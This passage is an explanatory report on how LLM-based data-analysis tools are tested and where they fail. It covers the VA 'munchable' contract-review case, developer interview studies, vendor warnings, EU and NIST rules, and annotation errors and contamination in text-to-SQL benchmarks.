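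Tables have the same problem. If a tool passes the model the first 1,000 rows of a sales file sorted by date, a "total for the year" might cover only January to March. The user has a better chance of noticing this error, because the total will be far too low or the chart will stop in March. If the rows are in random order, the total will still be too low, but an average or a percentage may look reasonable.

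The format of the data also matters because the model receives a table as text. A date written 03/04/2026 could be in March or April. If converting the table to text drops an empty cell, the values after it may end up under the wrong headings. These mistakes put plausible numbers in the wrong place, and a user is likely to spot them only by comparing a few values with the original file.

The required form of the answer can also affect the result. McLaren and colleagues cite a study by Atreja and colleagues, which found that models were less accurate and less likely to follow the instructions when asked for a numerical score instead of a named label. Details that people mostly ignore, such as typing errors and the order of the options, also affect models' answers. The labelling studies here don't compare table layouts, so a builder who wants to know whether a different layout would help has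 to try both on the same questions.

### Temperature and running code

The sampling temperature makes the model's answers more or less random by adjusting the probability of each possible next piece of text:

```
adjusted probability ∝ (original probability)^(1 / temperature)
```

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the adjusted probabilities are scaled to add up to 100%. Suppose that, for a question about profit, the model gives a 60% probability to using the net revenue column and 40% to subtracting cost from revenue. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, they become 69% and 31%. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of using net revenue approaches 100%.

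If the user wanted cost subtracted, the tool is right 40% of the time at a temperature of 1 and never at 0. A low temperature makes answers more repeatable, which people usually want for a sales figure, but it doesn't make them correct. Baumann and colleagues set the temperature to 0 throughout and still got the error rates above. The downloadable models in the McLaren study ran at their default temperatures, between 0.6 and 1.

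A user can detect a temperature that is too high by asking the same question several times and getting different answers, unless the tool is returning a stored result. Repeating the question is nearly useless as a check at a low temperature, because the tool will probably repeat any wrong answer.

A total that is slightly wrong, or that changes when the user asks again, is a typical sign that code execution is off. A user can check the total by adding up one column in a spreadsheet. Switching code execution on also avoids some length limits, since a program can process a million rows even if the model's input includes only the first ten.

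That works for counting and adding, but not for judging what a text means. A short program can add up the value of 10,000 contracts from a database. But the model has to read the contracts to decide which ones a hospital can do without, and then all the settings above affect the result.

### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and benefits for former members of the military, used a model for almost exactly this task. In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, wrote a program to review VA contracts. It labelled contracts "munchable" if the VA could supposedly cancel them. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and the flagged contracts from a source and published an analysis in June 2025.

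Lavingia had no experience in health care or government and finished the first version on his second day. A presidential order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts. He used an older OpenAI model and told ProPublica he had to, because the VA had already contracted for it. The program sent the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, roughly the first few pages. Experts pointed out that OpenAI had models that could take in more than 50 times as much.

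In the first of the program's two passes, the model extracted details such as each contract's total value. It put about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Sometimes the text was an outdated version of the contract, and sometimes the model picked up an unrelated number from the page. The model didn't need to extract the values, because public databases such as USASpending already listed them.

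In the second pass, the model classified each contract as "munchable" or not. The prompt instructed it to spare "direct patient care" and to flag work that VA staff could do themselves. The prompt didn't define terms such as "core medical/benefits" or explain how the VA operates or which contracts the law requires. The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts, including some for office internet service, which the model described as several layers removed from patient care.

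Another contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients who can't move themselves. The model entered "not found" in every field, then treated the contract as one for administrative support and flagged it.

Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and blamed them partly on a lack of time and proper tools. He said that VA staff later corrected the wrong contract values, that he had always expected others to vet the list, and that nobody cancelled a contract "without human review". He also told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." The VA said that its employees, including contracting experts, reviewed contracts several times before any decision. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen flagged contracts, but couldn't establish how many cancellations were due to the tool.

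Human review may well have caught many of the errors, but the conditions for it were poor. Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026) summarises a later review by the VA's inspector general. On one day in February 2025, before the tool existed, officials received 1,049 contract actions and had under 11 hours to review them and report back. In May, the VA told Congress that a contract action worth about $74 million was worth more than $21 billion, after a tracking dashboard miscalculated. The account doesn't connect that figure to Lavingia's program, but it shows that an absurd contract value could get past the department's staff in the same period. Heckman's *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (2026) reports that the inspector general also found that the VA generally followed the rules for ending contracts.

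### What a small test would have revealed

Some of these failures were easy to find. Sorting the results by value takes a minute and no expertise, and it would have shown about 1,100 contracts with the same price. Looking up 30 random contracts in USASpending would have given a reference answer for each value. If an error affects one contract in ten, a random sample of 30 will include at least one affected contract about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰).

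The cut at 10,000 characters was just as easy to test. Lavingia could have taken a few long contracts, given the model a later section of each, and checked whether its decision changed. If the older model couldn't process a whole contract, the program could have sent it in parts. Testing a blank page would also have helped, since a tool that flags a contract it has no information about will probably flag a blank page. The remedy is to let the model answer "not enough information" and pass those contracts to a person.

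A test would also have exposed the undefined criteria, although less directly. Getting reference answers for the second pass would have meant asking two or three experienced VA employees to label the same 30 contracts. If they disagreed about whether internet service or lift maintenance supports patient care, the instructions were too vague for a model as well. ProPublica found that the only clarifications based on past errors addressed cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought that one of these probably followed a complaint from a DOGE colleague that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. A test set that included contracts the VA clearly needed would have shown how many of them the model wrongly flagged after each such change.

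Other parts of the tool were policy choices, which an accuracy score couldn't have settled. The administration wanted to end diversity programmes and bring work in-house, and a model that followed its instructions perfectly would still have flagged contracts on those grounds. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies the government's use of AI, objected that many of the listed services are cheaper to buy from outside, and that doing them in-house could take staff away from patients. Lavingia himself noted that the VA couldn't hire for this work during a hiring freeze.

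Officials were also responsible for the 30-day deadline and the decision to use a model at all. By testing the tool, they could have learned how often it misapplied their criteria, and so how much checking its list needed. They would still have had to decide whether "direct patient care" was the right criterion.

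## How tool builders choose and test their models

Few teams release an LLM-based analytic tool without testing it, but more test something other than whether its answers are correct for its intended users. Brossier and colleagues recorded how the teams behind the 48 research systems they studied chose a model and what they evaluated.

Twenty-eight of the systems used OpenAI's GPT models. Most teams gave no reason for their choice or said only that OpenAI's models were the state of the art, and few compared models. Brossier and colleagues find this unsurprising because few alternatives existed when ChatGPT came out. Teams that tried only one model can't know whether GPT was the best option, though it may well have been for many of these systems.

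| What the teams did | Number of systems |
| --- | --- |
| Studied people using the system | 25 of 48 |
| Tested it without outside users | 28 of 48 |
| Used a benchmark | 7 of 48 |
| Reported no evaluation | 4 of 48 |
| Asked study participants for ratings | 19 of 25 |
| Measured performance or accuracy in the user study | 10 of 25 |

The first two rows overlap because nine teams did both. The user studies had an average of 13.8 participants, which is normal for visualization research. Typically, the researchers watched people use the system, interviewed them and gave them a questionnaire about things like ease of use, helpfulness, enjoyment and trustworthiness. Trustworthiness ratings are useful, but they don't measure how often the tool is right.

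At most 17 of the 48 teams measured performance with users or ran a benchmark. Several others wrote their own test questions. For VOICE, a system that lets people explore 3D models of molecules by talking to it, the team wrote 92 requests that the system was designed to handle and 41 that it wasn't. VOICE handled 90% of the first group correctly, and the team rated 43% of its responses to the second group as partially correct. The second result matters too, because someone using a tool for the first time doesn't know which requests its builders planned for.

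Only three of the 25 user studies included novices, and five more had participants of mixed expertise. This choice of participants is reasonable for the many systems meant for data analysts. But it provides little evidence of how such a system would work for non-specialists, who are less likely to use column names in their questions or to notice that a chart shows the wrong field.

These are research prototypes, and most of the people who built them wanted to demonstrate a new way of interacting with charts, not to sell a product. The pattern also predates LLMs. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022), Ben Hutchinson, Negar Rostamzadeh and colleagues examined papers from leading conferences on computer vision and language processing. They found that researchers relied on a few evaluation methods and neglected much of what someone would need to know to judge whether a model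 suited a particular application. Those researchers mostly measured accuracy on standard data and didn't study users, whereas many of the visualization teams studied users but didn't measure accuracy. Neither approach shows how often a tool answers its own users' questions correctly.

### How developers compare models

Palani and Setlur interviewed 22 people who develop conversational tools for data analysis, including engineers, designers, researchers and product managers. They identified five difficulties with testing:

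- Developers mostly compared models by hand. One kept a tab for each model, with screenshots, and looked through them for charts that had dropped a category.
- Public benchmarks didn't match the developers' own tasks. They needed to test things like vague dates and ambiguous field names.
- Models that did well in papers or demonstrations often failed on a company's internal data.
- Running the tests took programming skills, and the results came out as logs that product managers couldn't interpret.
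- The usual scores marked an answer right or wrong, when many charts were partly right. One developer said that some of these were close enough to be useful, while others looked valid and were misleading.

Palani and Setlur work at Tableau. They began with experts at one large technology company and asked them for referrals, so many of the 22 interviewees may share the same habits and software. They also had a solution in mind, since the interviews informed the design of Lexara, their own testing toolkit. But a large company with specialists in the subject should find testing easier than most companies do, so smaller builders probably have at least as much trouble.

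Some of these developers did test systematically. One described running a benchmark on real data and recording accuracy, cost and speed. But Palani and Setlur found that such tests didn't cover everything developers needed to know about their own field.

### When test results change nothing

Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, looked at what happens after a team runs a test. In early 2025 they interviewed 19 people who build products on existing LLMs, in fields such as health care, law and education. Most of the products handled text or speech rather than charts.

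Twelve of the 19 interviewees said they started with "vibe checks", trying the product informally and judging the answers by feel. Seventeen collected user feedback, 15 worked with experts in the subject, and 13 used some kind of automated test. But 17 had trouble turning the results into improvements, which is the gap the paper's title refers to.

One reason is that the results were often too vague to act on. A tester told one team that its chatbot sounded patronizing. The team believed her, but didn't know whether to change the instructions, the length of the answers or the persona. Another interviewee pointed out that a score of 4.6 out of 10 is hard to improve without knowing what caused it. The fault could be in the model, the prompt, the settings, the software that selects which documents the model sees, or some combination of these.

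Some teams also hadn't decided what they would do about a bad result. One team measured "groundedness", or how well the documents given to its chatbot supported the chatbot's answers. An interviewee asked the developers what they would do if the score was 0.5, and the best answer they gave was to monitor for trends. When the interviewee asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody answered. Another interviewee described teams that learned about problems late in development and released the product anyway.

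Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary adaptation to LLMs and that researchers should help teams do them more systematically instead of replacing them. This is convincing for a creative writing assistant, where someone has to judge whether a line sounds like the character, but less so for an analytic tool. Many of the questions people ask an analytic tool have one right answer, so teams need to check its answers even if they feel good about the tool.

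Errors in an analytic tool are also easier to trace, because many tools produce a query that someone can read. If a team tests 50 questions and gets 12 wrong answers, it might read the 12 queries and find that eight used net revenue for "profit". The team can then add a definition of profit and rerun the test or, if a definition already existed, check whether the tool passed it to the model.

One interviewee's method would suit analytic tools well. The team lists what the product must not do, turns each item into a requirement, and links every test to a requirement, so a failed test shows which requirement the product doesn't meet. For the sales tool, one requirement might be that it never presents revenue as profit.

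### Why correctness goes unmeasured

Testing might take longer than a team expects. If it takes 20 minutes to write a question and work out the reference answer, 50 questions take about 17 hours. Asking each question three times on four models produces 600 answers, which take another 10 hours to score by hand at a minute each. The team can reuse the questions, but it has to score new answers whenever it changes the prompt or the model. People with the right knowledge may also be expensive or unwilling to do the work. In the van der Maden study, one interviewee said that colleagues found it boring and time-consuming.

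Rich companies have the same problem, so cost isn't the whole explanation. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, of Microsoft teams that were adding LLMs to software. Only 36.3% had proper ways to evaluate the LLMs.

A harder problem is the lack of reference answers, because a builder with many customers has neither their data nor their definitions. It can test the tool on sample data, but developers in the Lexara interviews found that good results there may not carry over to customers' data. It can also ask customers for real questions and answers, but a customer's own departments may disagree about the answers. Some teams in the van der Maden study launched their products without evaluating them. One interviewee said it was hard to know what good performance looked like before the product was in use.

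Demonstrations can hide a tool's errors because the presenter chooses the data and the questions, and has usually tried them beforehand. Even if the questions were not selected, a tool that is right only 80% of the time would answer all five questions in a demonstration correctly about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If the presenter drops the questions that failed in rehearsal, the demonstration will nearly always go well. Van der Maden and colleagues report that some teams' own tests had the same weakness, because they covered only the "happy path", where the user does what the builder expects.

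The way companies fund projects can also discourage testing. One designer said that an early-stage project has to make the best possible case for itself when it competes for money inside the company. User-centred evaluations mattered only as far as they advanced the project. A team in that position has much more reason to show managers an impressive chart than to spend a week finding out how often its charts are wrong.

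After release, many builders rely on user ratings, such as a thumbs-up. These show whether people like the tool and can reveal some errors. But one interviewee, who worked on voice systems for cars, described sessions in which the model did something only roughly related to the user's request. Technical staff considered this a bug, but the users were delighted and said the model had done just what they wanted.

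That may be a success in a car, but in an analytic tool, a manager who asks for profit and gets a rising line of net revenue might press the same button, and the builder would count a wrong answer as a good one. Ratings miss errors that users don't notice, so they are least useful for the plausible mistakes that do the most harm. Another interviewee, working on legal research, said that a thumbs-down doesn't reveal what went wrong. Some teams therefore ask dissatisfied users to choose a reason from a menu, which helps with diagnosis but still depends on the user noticing the problem.

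### Who is responsible for testing

The four parties behind an analytic tool can each test part of it:

| Party | What it can test | What it usually lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | General skill at writing queries and code | The tool's instructions and the customers' data |
| Tool builder | The whole tool on sample data | Each customer's data and definitions |
| Deploying organisation | The tool on its own questions and data | Full control of the configuration, and often experience with testing |
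| User | Single answers on a subject they know | Enough checked answers to work out an error rate |

This division makes it easy for everyone to assume that somebody else has tested the tool. The builder sees the model's high benchmark scores, the deploying organisation sees a well-known company's product and assumes the company has checked it, and the user sees that the employer has approved it. These are reasonable grounds for trying the tool, but none of them measures how well it answers the organisation's questions.

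People working on the same product may also have different priorities. An interviewee who worked on software for analysing legal documents told van der Maden and colleagues that the employer cared most about preventing hallucinations (statements the model makes up). The vendor and the users probably had other priorities, and the engineers looked at the technical settings. Each group could be satisfied with its own results even if no one had checked whether the answers were right for the users.

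The deploying organisation is usually best placed to run the final test, since it has both the finished tool and the people who know the correct answers. But it can't test properly if the builder changes the model without notice, or if the only way to run 50 questions is to type them in one at a time. A builder that wants its customers to verify results could let them run a set of questions together, export the queries and see which model version produced each answer.

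Testing is harder when users can choose the model. According to Microsoft's user FAQ *What is Copilot in Excel?*, people with certain subscriptions can switch between Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models, or let Copilot choose. The choice lasts only until the user closes Excel. Two colleagues could therefore be using different models, and a test of one model would not cover the other.

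In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues argued that policymakers, journalists and researchers often discuss whether an AI system is ethical without first asking whether it works. Using real cases, they sorted the failures of deployed systems into impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, problems that appear after release, and false or exaggerated claims about what a system can do. An analytic tool that works on the builder's sample data but fails on a customer's would have a problem that appears after release. It could also be a case of false claims if the seller had promised that it would work on any data.

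### What vendors warn against

Vendors' help pages are often more cautious than their advertising. Microsoft recommended Excel's COPILOT function, since withdrawn, for tasks where "deterministic accuracy is not required", such as summarising feedback. It advised against using the function for calculations, lookups and high-stakes work such as financial reporting and legal documents. It also warned that results might change even if the inputs stayed the same, because it planned to update the model.

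The main Copilot assistant in Excel is still available, with a similar warning. Microsoft advises users to avoid it "for decisions in sensitive areas such as finance, legal, or medical topics". It adds that Copilot's explanations are fluent but can be inaccurate, and tells users to verify anything Copilot creates before relying on it.

In its advertising, however, Microsoft presents the same assistant as a tool for finance professionals. *Copilot in Excel built for the era of frontier finance* (June 2026) suggests uses that include closing the books, updating forecasts, valuing companies and finding firms to acquire. Microsoft writes that it tests new features on benchmarks that reflect the daily work of finance teams, and that it uses real modelling cases from the Financial Modeling Institute, which certifies financial modellers. Microsoft's own finance department also uses Copilot and reports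 where it falls short.

This sounds like serious testing, and much closer to the actual work than a general benchmark. The announcement links to a longer account of the evaluation but gives no scores itself, so customers who read only the announcement can't tell whether Copilot gets 70% or 99% of the finance tasks right, or which kinds it gets wrong. When Microsoft introduced Agent Mode in Excel in 2025, it did report its accuracy, which was 57.2% on the 912 tasks of SpreadsheetBench, a public benchmark. That figure is far too old to describe today's product, but customers at the time could see from it that they should expect a lot of errors.

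An accountant can follow both pages by having Copilot draft a comparison of actual and planned spending, checking it, and making the decision personally. Microsoft has added features that make checking easier, such as a plan the user can read before Copilot edits anything and links to the cells it changed. A non-specialist who can't judge the plan or the formulas gets less help from these features and has to rely on the general warning.

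The user page also describes how Microsoft evaluated Copilot in Excel. Microsoft reports extensive manual and automatic testing on internal and public data, but the only tests it specifies there are for offensive or malicious prompts and responses. Those tests are necessary, yet an inoffensive answer can still contain a wrong total. This is close to what Raji and colleagues criticized, although Microsoft again links to a fuller account.

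A warning that covers all of finance is too broad to help a finance department much once it has bought the tool, but it does give the department a good place to start testing. If the vendor advises against a use the organisation is considering, the organisation should test that use first or rule it out.

### What the law and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act places duties on "deployers", a term that covers organisations using AI systems in their work, but it doesn't require every deployer to measure the accuracy of every analytic tool. The duty that applies most widely concerns AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly, and the EU weakened it in July 2026. Deployers and providers previously had to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now have to take measures to support its development, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into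 force, amending the AI Act*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that no specific level is expected under the new text.

A company could probably meet this duty with a training course on Copilot and its limits. The course might make staff more careful, but they wouldn't learn from it how often Copilot is wrong about the company's own figures.

The Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit and access to public services. A tool that charts monthly sales would normally not be high-risk, but the same underlying software could be if it were used to rank employees for promotion. An organisation that uses a general tool for a high-risk purpose can also take on the legal duties of a provider, which are heavier than those of a deployer.

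Deployers of high-risk systems will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. Where they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. The provider must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions. The stated level would give customers more information than today's general warnings, although it may not apply to a particular customer's data.

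None of these high-risk duties is in force yet. White & Case reports that the July amendment postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay was meant to give businesses time to apply technical standards, many of which are unfinished.

In the United States, the main official guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It is voluntary but more direct than the AI Act about testing. NIST advises organisations to measure a system's performance under conditions similar to those of its intended use, to show that it is valid and reliable before deployment, and to document how far the results apply beyond the test conditions. It also recommends putting in writing who is responsible for measuring and managing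 the risks, which would help with the problem of four parties each relying on the others.

NIST added a supplement on generative AI to its AI Risk Management Framework in July 2024. One of its suggested actions is to avoid drawing conclusions about a system's abilities from narrow, unsystematic or anecdotal assessments. A sales demonstration is an assessment of this kind. The framework doesn't set a minimum accuracy or a number of test questions, so an organisation that follows it still has to decide how good the tool needs to be for each use.

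## Why public benchmark scores do not show that a tool fits its task

A benchmark assesses a model far more systematically than a sales demonstration does, so a builder has a better reason to pick the highest-scoring model than to pick one because its charts look good. But the builder can infer the tool's accuracy from the model's score only if the benchmark's reference answers are right, its questions resemble the ones people will ask, the model wasn't trained on those questions, and the score measures what users need.

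### How text-to-SQL benchmarks work

A text-to-SQL benchmark contains questions, the databases they refer to, and a reference query for each question, usually the work of a human annotator. The model receives the question and a description of the database and writes its own query. A program then runs both queries and compares the results. Suppose a benchmark included the invented sales table from the first section and asked for the profit in Year 2:

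| Query | What it calculates | Result | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | Subtracts cost from net revenue in each row, then adds up | 25 | |
| Model A | Adds up net revenue, adds up cost, then subtracts | 25 | Right |
| Model B | Adds up net revenue | 120 | Wrong |

The usual score, called execution accuracy, is the share of questions on which the two results match:

```
execution accuracy = questions with matching results / all questions
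```

An older measure, exact match, compares the text of the queries. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) points out that it gives no credit for a query that is written differently but returns the right result. Model A would therefore fail on this measure.

The best-known benchmarks of this kind are Spider (2018), BIRD (2023) and Spider 2.0. BIRD has larger and more realistic databases than Spider, and Spider 2.0 imitates work on company databases. BIRD's public leaderboard ranks about 100 systems, each made up of a model and the software around it.

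### Faulty reference answers

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked whether the reference answers in two of these benchmarks are right. They first had OpenAI's o3 model query the databases and report any faults it found. Two members of the team independently checked every reported fault, and the team then looked for similar ones in other questions. They added faults from an earlier audit by the company Arcwise.

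In BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD, 263 of the 498 questions had errors (52.8%). In Spider 2.0-Snow, the version of Spider 2.0 for Snowflake databases, 76 of the 121 questions with public reference queries had errors (62.8%).

One BIRD question asks which of California's state special schools has the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. The reference query ends like this:

```
ORDER BY "Enrollment (K-12)" DESC LIMIT 1
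```

The reference query returns the school with the highest K-12 enrolment, which includes kindergarten, but the question asks only about grades 1 to 12. Suppose one school has 300 pupils, 60 of them in kindergarten, and another has 280, with 10 in kindergarten. The second has more pupils in grades 1 to 12 (270 to 240), but the reference answer is the first, so a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong.

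The most common error in both benchmarks was a misunderstanding of the data, which affected 152 of the 263 faulty questions in BIRD Mini-Dev. For instance, some reference queries about schools did not exclude rows for school districts. This is the same kind of mistake as charting net revenue for "profit", except that a person made it while writing the answer key. In addition, 78 questions were ambiguous, 77 had a query that didn't match the question's wording, and 28 relied on wrong background knowledge. Some questions had several faults.

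Some of these faults don't make the reference result wrong. For example, Jin and colleagues counted as faulty a question that didn't specify whether to return a driver's name or ID number, and a formula that gets some patients' ages wrong by a year. Arcwise had found errors in fewer of the same BIRD questions, but still in 32%, or about one in three. Spider 2.0's current error rate may also be lower, because its maintainers updated the reference queries in October 2025, after the team had taken its copy.

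### What happened when the team corrected the answers

The team then took 100 random questions from BIRD's full development set, corrected the 48 that had errors, and ran 16 openly available systems on both versions. Scores changed by between −7% and +31% in relative terms. The biggest gain was for CHESS, which rose from 62% to 81%, and the biggest loss was for SFT CodeS-15B, which fell from 56% to 52%. The ranking changed a lot:

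| System | Rank on the original questions | Rank on the corrected questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

A company that chose the leader, Contextual-SQL, would have passed over six systems that did better on the corrected questions. The rankings on the original and corrected versions had a correlation of only 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The systems' ranking on the original 100 questions was similar to their ranking on the full development set (a correlation of 0.85), so the sample was not unusual.

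A few points can separate many systems, so a move of nine places is less dramatic than it sounds. GSR's score rose by 3%, but it fell nine places because most of the others improved much more. Besides replacing wrong answers, the team rewrote 19 questions, often to make them clearer. CHESS gained marks on 26 corrected questions, and on 12 of these the team had corrected only the reference query. For 11 of the 12, CHESS's query for the original question already matched the corrected reference. Much of the rest of its gain came from questions where the team had also clarified the wording or the background information.

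A system can also gain marks by making the same mistake as the answer key. *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, by Jin, Choi and colleagues, is an earlier, shorter version of the audit. It examines six questions on which OpenSearch-SQL lost marks after the team corrected the reference query and changed nothing else. On four of them, both the system and the annotators had counted repeated entries more than once, so the original benchmark had marked the system's wrong answers as correct.

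The shorter version also reports that CHESS and OpenSearch-SQL wrote their queries with different releases of GPT-4o. After correction they scored 81% and 69%. A builder couldn't have predicted which of these scores to expect from a score for GPT-4o alone, because the difference came largely from the software around the model.

All 16 systems are old by the standards of late 2026. Today's models would probably do better on correct questions, but they may do worse on faulty ones because they are less likely to repeat the annotator's mistake. As models improve, wrong reference answers will therefore account for a growing share of the errors counted in a benchmark score.

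### Wrong queries that pass

Comparing results can let a wrong query pass even when the reference query is right. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) gives the example of a query that should select employees with salaries above 50,000 but omits the salary condition. If everyone in the test data who meets the other conditions earns more than that, the query passes.

The same thing can happen by accident in a real benchmark. One BIRD question asks which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and the reference query sorts them alphabetically, so it would treat an 11-minute lap as faster than a 2-minute one. No lap in the original data was long enough to expose the error, so Jin and colleagues added an invented driver with an 11-minute lap.

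Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) automated this idea in *SpotIt*. Their program takes two queries that gave the same result and searches for a small invented database on which their results differ. They applied it to ten leading systems on BIRD. When they no longer counted a query as correct if its result differed from the reference query's on such a database, scores fell by 10 to 14 points, and the top system dropped to fourth.

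These lower scores are also inaccurate, because some reference queries are wrong. The team read 50 of the top system's mismatches and judged that its query was at fault in 26% of them. The reference query was wrong more often. On 36 questions, all ten systems had passed the original test but differed from the reference under the stricter one. The reference was faulty in 31 of these, the question was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in two.

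One of the ambiguous questions asks how many male patients with a certain disease had tests between 1995 and 1997 and didn't stay in hospital. The reference query counts examinations, while one system's query counted patients. Both returned 2 on the test database, but on a hospital's full records the two counts could differ widely. The examination count would suit someone planning staff time, and the patient count would suit someone studying the disease. When the counts differ, a benchmark with one reference answer can count only one of them as correct.

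### Tidy questions and real ones

People using an analytic tool rarely write questions that have one clear meaning and include all the necessary information. The logs that Palani and Setlur collected for Lexara contain several ambiguous or incomplete questions besides "Show me profit over time".

One user asked for the top 10 furniture products "by sales region with high profit". This could mean the best-selling products that also have high profits, grouped by region, or the best-selling products in the regions with high profits. Either reading would produce a chart that looks like a sensible answer. The model used the second, and its output did not mention the first.

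Other requests depended on what came before. A user who had been looking at product categories asked, "Which of these categories had the highest growth?" The tool failed to identify which categories "these" meant and filtered them all out, leaving an empty chart. Another user asked for 2023 sales only and then for a comparison of East and West, expecting the comparison to cover only 2023. If a tool drops the 2023 filter, it will draw a valid comparison of the regions over all years, and checking the chart against the second request alone would not reveal the error.

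These users were professionals, and non-specialists probably leave at least as much unsaid.

Benchmarks have become more realistic in some of these respects. SParC and CoSQL, both from 2019, include follow-up questions, and Spider 2.0 has multi-step tasks. *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (2026) compares Spider, BIRD and Spider 2.0 and concludes that they are "not interchangeable", because each tests different difficulties. BIRD also supplies background knowledge with its questions, such as a note that "slowest time" means the maximum value in the time column. An organisation's tool has such notes only if somebody has written them.

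A system's score on one benchmark can be a poor predictor of its score on another. In the SpotIt study, OmniSQL scored 67% on BIRD but 34% on 135 questions from Spider 2.0. A company's own questions might be easier than either benchmark if most ask for monthly totals from one table, or harder if they use terms that nobody has defined.

### Questions the model has seen before

Developers train models on text from the internet, where public benchmarks are also published. A model may therefore have seen a benchmark's questions and reference queries during training, which researchers call contamination. A contaminated model might score well on the benchmark without being able to answer new questions.

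Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs that a model has seen a benchmark's questions. In *SPENCE*, Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write ten new versions of each benchmark question and ranked them by how far their grammar departed from the original. They gave the questions to six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3. A model that can interpret the question should do about as well on a reworded version, but one that has partly memorized the original may do worse as the wording moves away from it.

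Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for every model on the most distant versions of Spider, the oldest benchmark tested, but hardly changed on those of BIRD, the newest.

This pattern is consistent with contamination but doesn't prove it. Safarzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that old and new benchmarks also differ in difficulty and style. Some rewordings may also have changed the questions' meaning, since people who checked a sample from Spider judged a little over 85% of them equivalent to the originals. But that share was about the same for near and distant rewordings, so changes in meaning can't easily explain why accuracy kept falling. When the team had another model reword the Spider questions, the three models they retested lost 6 to 8 points, which suggests that the size of the effect depends partly on which model does the rewording.

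For a company choosing a tool, the drop matters more than its cause, because its staff won't phrase their questions the way Spider does. The BIRD result is more reassuring, though it applies only to the models in the study. BIRD's development questions have been public since 2023, so there has been more chance for newer models to be trained on them. BIRD's maintainers also keep a test set hidden, which gives better protection against this. An organisation gets similar protection if it tests a tool on unpublished questions about its own data.

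### What the score leaves out

Even when a benchmark's reference answers are correct and its questions are new, execution accuracy measures only whether a query's result matches the reference result. *SQLMorph* (2026) argues that this treats a result with one missing row the same as a completely irrelevant one, and a harmless extra column the same as a real error. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) makes a similar point about extra columns, which a user can often notice and ignore.

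SQLMorph instead compares the results cell by cell. Precision is the share of the tool's cells that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct cells that the tool found. Suppose someone asks for profit in each month of the year, so the right answer has 24 cells: 12 month names and 12 amounts. Execution accuracy gives zero both to a tool that only leaves out December and to one that lists all 12 months but gives net revenue instead of profit. Compared cell by cell, the first tool has a precision of 100% and a recall of 92% (22 of 24), and the second scores 50% on both measures because its month names are right.

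The cell scores make it easier to see what went wrong in the first case. In the second, an answer with no correct amounts gets half marks. Neither measure accounts for how much harm an error would do.

BIRD's comparison also ignores row order. In the Lexara logs, a user asked for the "top 10 states by profit" and complained that the tool hadn't sorted them from highest to lowest. If the tool returned the right ten states, BIRD's method would have marked the answer correct. Text-to-SQL scores don't cover the chart or the written explanation, which may be the only parts a non-specialist reads.

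### A model alone and a model with lay users

A benchmark normally tests a model without a user, and a large medical experiment shows how much difference a user can make. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search.

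When given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. The models' scores on medical exam questions didn't predict how well people did with them. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on exam questions about a topic while its users scored below 20% on the matching situation. Simulated participants, played by an LLM, also did better than the real ones.

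Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed the experiment to estimate where the accuracy was lost:

| Who describes the problem, and how | Who gives the final answer | Relevant condition named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors, in one complete message | Model | 95% |
| Lay users, in one message | Model | 83% |
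| Lay users, in a conversation | Model | 64% |
| Lay users, in a conversation | Lay users | 34% |

Raman and colleagues argue that better benchmarks, built from real users' questions and whole conversations, could account for the first two drops, which total 31 points. The last 30 points depend on what people do with the model's suggestions, which can only be measured by studying people. The split is approximate because changing the order of the steps would change the size of each drop. It also comes from a single experiment.

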